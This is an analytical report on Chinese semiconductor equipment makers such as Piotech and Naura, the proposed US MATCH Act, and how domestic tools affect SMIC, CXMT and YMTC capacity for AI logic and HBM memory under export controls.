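Piotech's revenue growth slowed to 1.8% in the third quarter, which the company attributes to the mix of tools that customers accepted in that period. Naura grew by 1.3% in the same quarter and said that shortages of certain materials had put pressure on deliveries, according to a *Securities Times* report of 30 October 2026. Demand appears to have held up. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers have record orders, but that limited supplies of components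 could delay the resulting revenue. An estimate of the domestic share based on 2026 revenue may therefore understate how much the fabs tried to buy from Chinese suppliers.

Piotech's operations used 36 million yuan of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after generating 2.83 billion in the same period of 2025. Receipts from customers fell from 7.17 billion to 5.75 billion even though revenue rose. 陈 quotes Piotech as saying that payment terms differed and that it spent more on purchases, taxes and wages. Because receipts include advance payments, the fall could also mean fewer new orders. However, according to broker notes summarised by the financial site 中财网 in November 2026, the order backlog was still growing.

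Piotech can afford a year of weak cash flow because its share sale raised about 4.6 billion yuan. The sale and the year's profit more than doubled shareholders' equity, to 13.8 billion yuan. Piotech also plans to buy Wuxi Shangji, which makes equipment for physical vapour deposition, the family of methods that includes sputtering. The purchase would give Piotech its first products in a part of the deposition market where Naura is already established.

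Other toolmakers are expanding in the same way. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed companies increased revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but that gross margins mostly didn't improve. Naura's fell from 41.4% to 39.4% over the first nine months. The company attributed this to the cost of upgrading parts in new products that customers were still testing, and to discounts for some customers that bought in bulk.

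Competition among the toolmakers is also intense. Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of a Chinese equipment industry association, said in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that many types of tool have ten or even twenty competing developers. Wang described price wars and a scramble for suppliers, but said there was less overlap among companies that make wafer-processing tools. Piotech's rising margin suggests price competition hasn't hurt it much so far.

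### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, could restrict the fabs' remaining foreign suppliers by extending US controls on chipmaking equipment to companies in allied countries. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The Dutch government argues that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls.

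The bill had not become law by 4 December. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures, apparently the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed and expected the combined text within days. Negotiators could still have weakened or dropped the parts about equipment.

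If the MATCH Act passes in a form that covers deposition tools, Chinese fabs could lose access to more machines from Tokyo Electron and ASM International, and Naura and Piotech would be the obvious replacements. Piotech wouldn't gain from restrictions on lithography machines, however, because a fab that can't get them for a new line has no use for the deposition tools either. The prospect of a law could also temporarily lower Chinese suppliers' share of equipment spending, if fabs hurry to buy foreign equipment while they still can.

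## What domestic tools add to capacity for AI logic and memory chips

A production line can make only as many wafers as the type of tool with the least capacity can process. A hypothetical fab with enough deposition tools for 50,000 wafers a month but enough lithography machines for only 30,000 can make 30,000, and another Piotech deposition tool would not raise output. If the fab instead had deposition tools for only 20,000 wafers because it had lost its American supplier, new Piotech tools could raise output by 10,000 a month before lithography became the limit.

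Finished AI processors work the same way. Each one combines logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute) with memory, usually HBM, which is a stack of DRAM dies with a very fast connection. A company with enough logic dies for two million processors but enough HBM for one million can finish only one million. In 2026, China had a greater shortage of HBM than of logic dies.

### Logic chips at SMIC and Hua Hong

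SMIC doesn't report output or yield for its advanced lines. In 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, the state-run Global Times reported in Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the increase to AI-related products, but these were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, so the revenue figure is weak evidence of AI processor output.

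SMIC's newest process is N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on it and found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on N6, TSMC's improved 7-nanometre process. Their paper, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, classes N+3 as third-generation 7-nanometre, while the research group Epoch AI puts it in a "5–7 nm" class. SMIC would match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process only with its next step, N+4, so there is no separate 5-nanometre output to report yet.

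Nobody outside SMIC has published a measured yield for N+3. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines produce substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend AI processor takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Analysts disagree about whether N+3 can viably make large AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that it can't, because yields on such large dies would be too low. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's current Ascend 950 to use N+3. Huawei's design partly reduces the yield problem, because the 950's two logic dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the two in the previous model, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. In an example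 from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a small phone chip yields only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same calculation, it would yield about 35% on a 400-square-millimetre die.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal also reported a plan to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI divides them by source of memory:

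| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI cautions that the smuggling figures are highly speculative. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but that target depended on the same scarce inputs.

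These numbers allow a rough check on whether SMIC's wafer supply limits Ascend production. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million good dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies, so at a 35% yield Huawei would need roughly 3,600 wafers a month. Even at a 10% yield it would need about 12,500, around a fifth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for the same lines, and N+3 capacity could be much smaller than the total. Still, the result supports SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend.

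Huawei could have enough wafers even while 15 competing designers face a shortage, if SMIC supplies Huawei first. That would resolve the apparent disagreement with *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), which describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

Hua Hong may eventually become a second source of advanced wafers. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+3 process and the older N+2 to Hua Hong and its affiliate HLMC on government orders. They give no production figures. For now, Hua Hong probably contributes only supporting parts for AI, such as power chips. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and SemiAnalysis notes that export controls don't cover all of them.

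### How repeated patterning uses up deposition tools

Without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, SMIC has to print with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In a single exposure, these can print lines with a pitch, the distance from one line to the next, of about 80 nanometres. To make finer lines, SMIC uses deposited films to multiply the ones it has printed:

1. The fab deposits mask films, prints widely spaced lines and etches them into the top film.
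2. It coats the lines with a thin, even film, usually by ALD.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
4. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch has halved.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 on those walls halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes N+3's transistor fins this way, reducing the pitch from 128 nanometres to 32. The lowest wiring layer, with a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, also appears to need two rounds. The equivalent layer on TSMC's N6 has a pitch of about 40 nanometres and needs only one.

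Ahmad and Wagner expect the next process, N+4, to shrink another wiring layer from 40 nanometres to about 35, which would take that layer from one round to two. Piotech sells ALD tools that can deposit the thin walls, usually made of silicon oxide or nitride, and PECVD tools for the carbon and silicon masks underneath. Each extra round can therefore increase its sales to a logic fab, even if the fab makes no more chips.

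Repeated patterning also puts more demands on lithography. The method produces long parallel lines, which the fab has to cut into useful shapes with further exposures. Each exposure must line up with the last, and extra deposition tools can't correct a misaligned cut. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that ASML's latest DUV machine aligns to within one nanometre, while the model it is allowed to sell to China aligns only to within 1.6.

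### DRAM and HBM at CXMT

CXMT's capacity roughly tripled from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post that relays industry reports. The post gives a 2026 target of about 300,000. Citrini Research expects 350,000 by the end of that year, close to the 375,000 it estimates for the American company Micron, TweakTown reports. Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) reported that CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM technology in September.

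CXMT's HBM is much less advanced. The company had aimed to launch HBM3, a generation that foreign companies have sold for years, in the first half of 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported after a spring trade fair that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production. Borecraft gives the end of 2026 as the target. TrendForce reports that, in CXMT's interim results, low-power DRAM brought in 65.86% of main business revenue and standard DRAM 31.60%, leaving about 2.5% for everything else, presumably including any HBM.

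Estimates of how much capacity CXMT is moving to HBM differ by a factor of two. Borecraft reports a shift of about 60,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's year-end figures of 5,000 for 2025, 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. The lower figures seem more plausible because CXMT's HBM had barely reached production. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished processor, so HBM wafers that CXMT starts in December 2026 will not add to AI chip output until May 2027. CXMT was due to finish developing the next generation, HBM3E, in 2027, which DIGITIMES put at three to four years behind SK Hynix of South Korea.

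CXMT's ordinary DRAM also helps AI directly. Half of Huawei's 2026 processors are 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to CXMT's low-power DRAM. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the HBM version. The 950PR is suited to processing a language model's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, but less suited to generating the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching data from memory.

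### 3D NAND and DRAM at YMTC

AI data centres need large amounts of the storage memory YMTC makes, but it can't replace HBM. Borecraft reports that each of YMTC's three new fabs could eventually make 100,000 wafers a month, and that about half of the new capacity is for DRAM. It also reports that YMTC has sent customers samples of low-power DRAM. The first of these fabs is expected to make 50,000 wafers a month in 2027. If half of them are DRAM, YMTC will add 25,000 DRAM wafers a month, less than a tenth of CXMT's capacity.

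YMTC also controls XMC, which has its own HBM project. According to Tom's Hardware, XMC bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month and planned to join the dies by hybrid bonding. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

### Where Piotech's tools fit

Piotech's filings and later reports give good evidence that its tools serve ordinary memory production, but much weaker evidence for HBM.

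| Chips | Job | Piotech tool | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND | Alternating oxide and nitride films | PECVD | Contributed to 2025 sales growth |
| Logic, DRAM and 3D NAND | Carbon masks for etching | PECVD | Contributed to 2025 sales growth |
| Logic and DRAM | Filling gaps with insulator | HDPCVD, SACVD, flowable CVD | In commercial use |
| DRAM | Even films in deep structures | ALD | In volume production; exact uses undisclosed |
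| 3D NAND | Joining memory and control wafers | Wafer-to-wafer bonding | In use |
| HBM | Joining DRAM dies without solder | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | Unconfirmed |

*박막 증착장비 '척형과기' 없으면 'CXMT'도 없다* (배, 2026), an August article in the South Korean outlet Newspim, says Piotech supplies CXMT with PECVD and ALD tools. It also says the two companies jointly test and improve deposition processes for new DRAM products. Piotech bought about 158 million yuan of shares in CXMT's 2026 stock-market listing. HBM starts with DRAM wafers, so these tools could help CXMT make more HBM even if Piotech never sells stacking machines.

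AMEC, which owns 7.3% of Piotech's shares, is now challenging Piotech in 3D NAND. In September 2026, AMEC launched its own PECVD tool for oxide-nitride stacks, which processes up to 16 wafers at once, according to TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026). A second Chinese supplier could help YMTC expand without necessarily helping Piotech.

The evidence on Piotech's bonding tools is less clear. Hybrid bonding presses two very flat surfaces together so that their copper contacts join directly, which allows far more connections in the same area than solder. Piotech said in its April 2026 prospectus that customers use its bonding tools for 3D NAND and image sensors, and that these tools can support HBM. A product table in the prospectus lists HBM as a main application of its die-to-wafer bonder, but elsewhere the company says only that it expects hybrid bonding to enter HBM production.

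Reports since April don't settle the question. 배 doesn't mention any bonding tools at CXMT, and TrendForce's September article reports only that Piotech exhibited equipment for 3D chips. CXMT has little need for hybrid bonders in its first HBM3. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that the company plans to join the dies with melted solder and fill the gaps between them with moulding compound. XMC is a more likely early customer, though there is no public sign of an order from it.

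Bonding equipment brought Piotech only 96 million yuan in 2024, about 2.3% of its revenue, according to 배, but the Chinese government evidently expects that to grow. A state chip fund invested up to 450 million yuan in Piotech's bonding subsidiary in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *Multi-Billion Boost Powers China’s 2025 Chip Equipment Drive* (2025).

Epoch AI lists the main foreign hybrid-bonding tools as free of export controls, so Chinese fabs can still import most of the bonders they need. For now, Piotech's bonders protect against future restrictions more than they add capacity. They could matter more later, because Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its AI processors from 2030 to make up for its less advanced manufacturing process.

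The US controls some other HBM equipment. The dies are connected through deep vertical holes, and Epoch AI lists the tools that fill those holes with metal as controlled. Piotech's tools can deposit insulating films, but filling the holes with metal requires sputtering and copper plating. Piotech's planned purchase of Wuxi Shangji might eventually help with the sputtering.

### Do the controls still limit AI chip supply?

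One view is that Chinese tools have weakened export controls by letting the fabs expand despite them. CXMT's growth is the strongest evidence. Citrini Research expects Chinese companies to reach a combined 1.41 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030, helped by state finance and fabs that take only a year to build. In logic, SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow by a third in 2027. Huawei has brought forward its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027.

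It isn't clear how much of this expansion depended on Chinese tools, though. Foreign suppliers still received more than three-quarters of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, and CXMT could buy more freely abroad than SMIC or YMTC. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment it had bought before 2022, plus some domestic tools. The growth so far could therefore be due to foreign tools that export controls still allowed, or that fabs had stockpiled, as much as to how well Piotech's machines work.

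The opposing view is that domestic deposition tools only move the limit to other steps, most obviously lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's toolmakers are aiming for five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes about 130, and a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to make a chip. Inspection is another weak point. TrendForce reports that the electron microscopes used to measure line widths have the second-lowest domestic share of any chip tool, after lithography. The Chinese company Wellrun has a model for volume production at 22 nanometres, but its 14-nanometre version is only for research and development. Shortages of imported components and low yields also limit output.

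Epoch AI provides the most detailed output estimate on this side. It estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese-made HBM, it estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of around a million H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

Those who think the controls are failing have no comparably detailed estimate for AI processors. The highest figures come from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that disagrees with them. It considered "very aggressive" assumptions of two million Huawei chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and concluded that even these numbers wouldn't make up for the chips' lower quality.

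Huawei would almost certainly make more chips in 2026 if the controls disappeared. Only 240,000 of its estimated 1.5 million processors use Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. Huawei could put HBM in far more of its chips if it could buy it freely from Samsung or SK Hynix. A comparison with Nvidia doesn't prove that the controls limit Huawei's production, because Huawei could trail Nvidia for many reasons, including weaker designs and software.

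The controls therefore still limit AI processors, though they have done much less to stop the growth of ordinary DRAM. HBM may not remain the main limit for long. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei would then depend more on how much computing power it can fit into each processor. Using larger logic dies, or more of them, would take more of SMIC's wafers and therefore more lithography.

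Several kinds of evidence could still change this picture:

- **HBM output:** A teardown of an Ascend 950DT could identify the maker of its memory. If CXMT is already well above 30,000 HBM wafers a month in early 2027, Epoch AI's estimates are too low.
- **Unused parts:** A growing stock of logic dies waiting for memory would confirm that HBM is the limit. Stacks of HBM waiting for logic would point to SMIC's capacity or yield.
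- **The equipment on new lines:** A list of tools by production step, with delivery dates, would separate real substitution from the use of foreign stockpiles. YMTC's third fab is the best candidate, but a 3D NAND fab would reveal little about the finest logic patterning.
- **Yield on large dies:** Good yields on 400-square-millimetre N+3 dies would undercut TechInsights' argument and mean that each lithography machine supports more AI chips than it now appears to.

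The MATCH Act could provide a harsher test of whether Chinese suppliers can sustain CXMT's growth on their own. If the act cut off Japanese and Dutch tools and CXMT kept expanding at its recent pace after using up its stockpiles, that would be strong evidence that they can.
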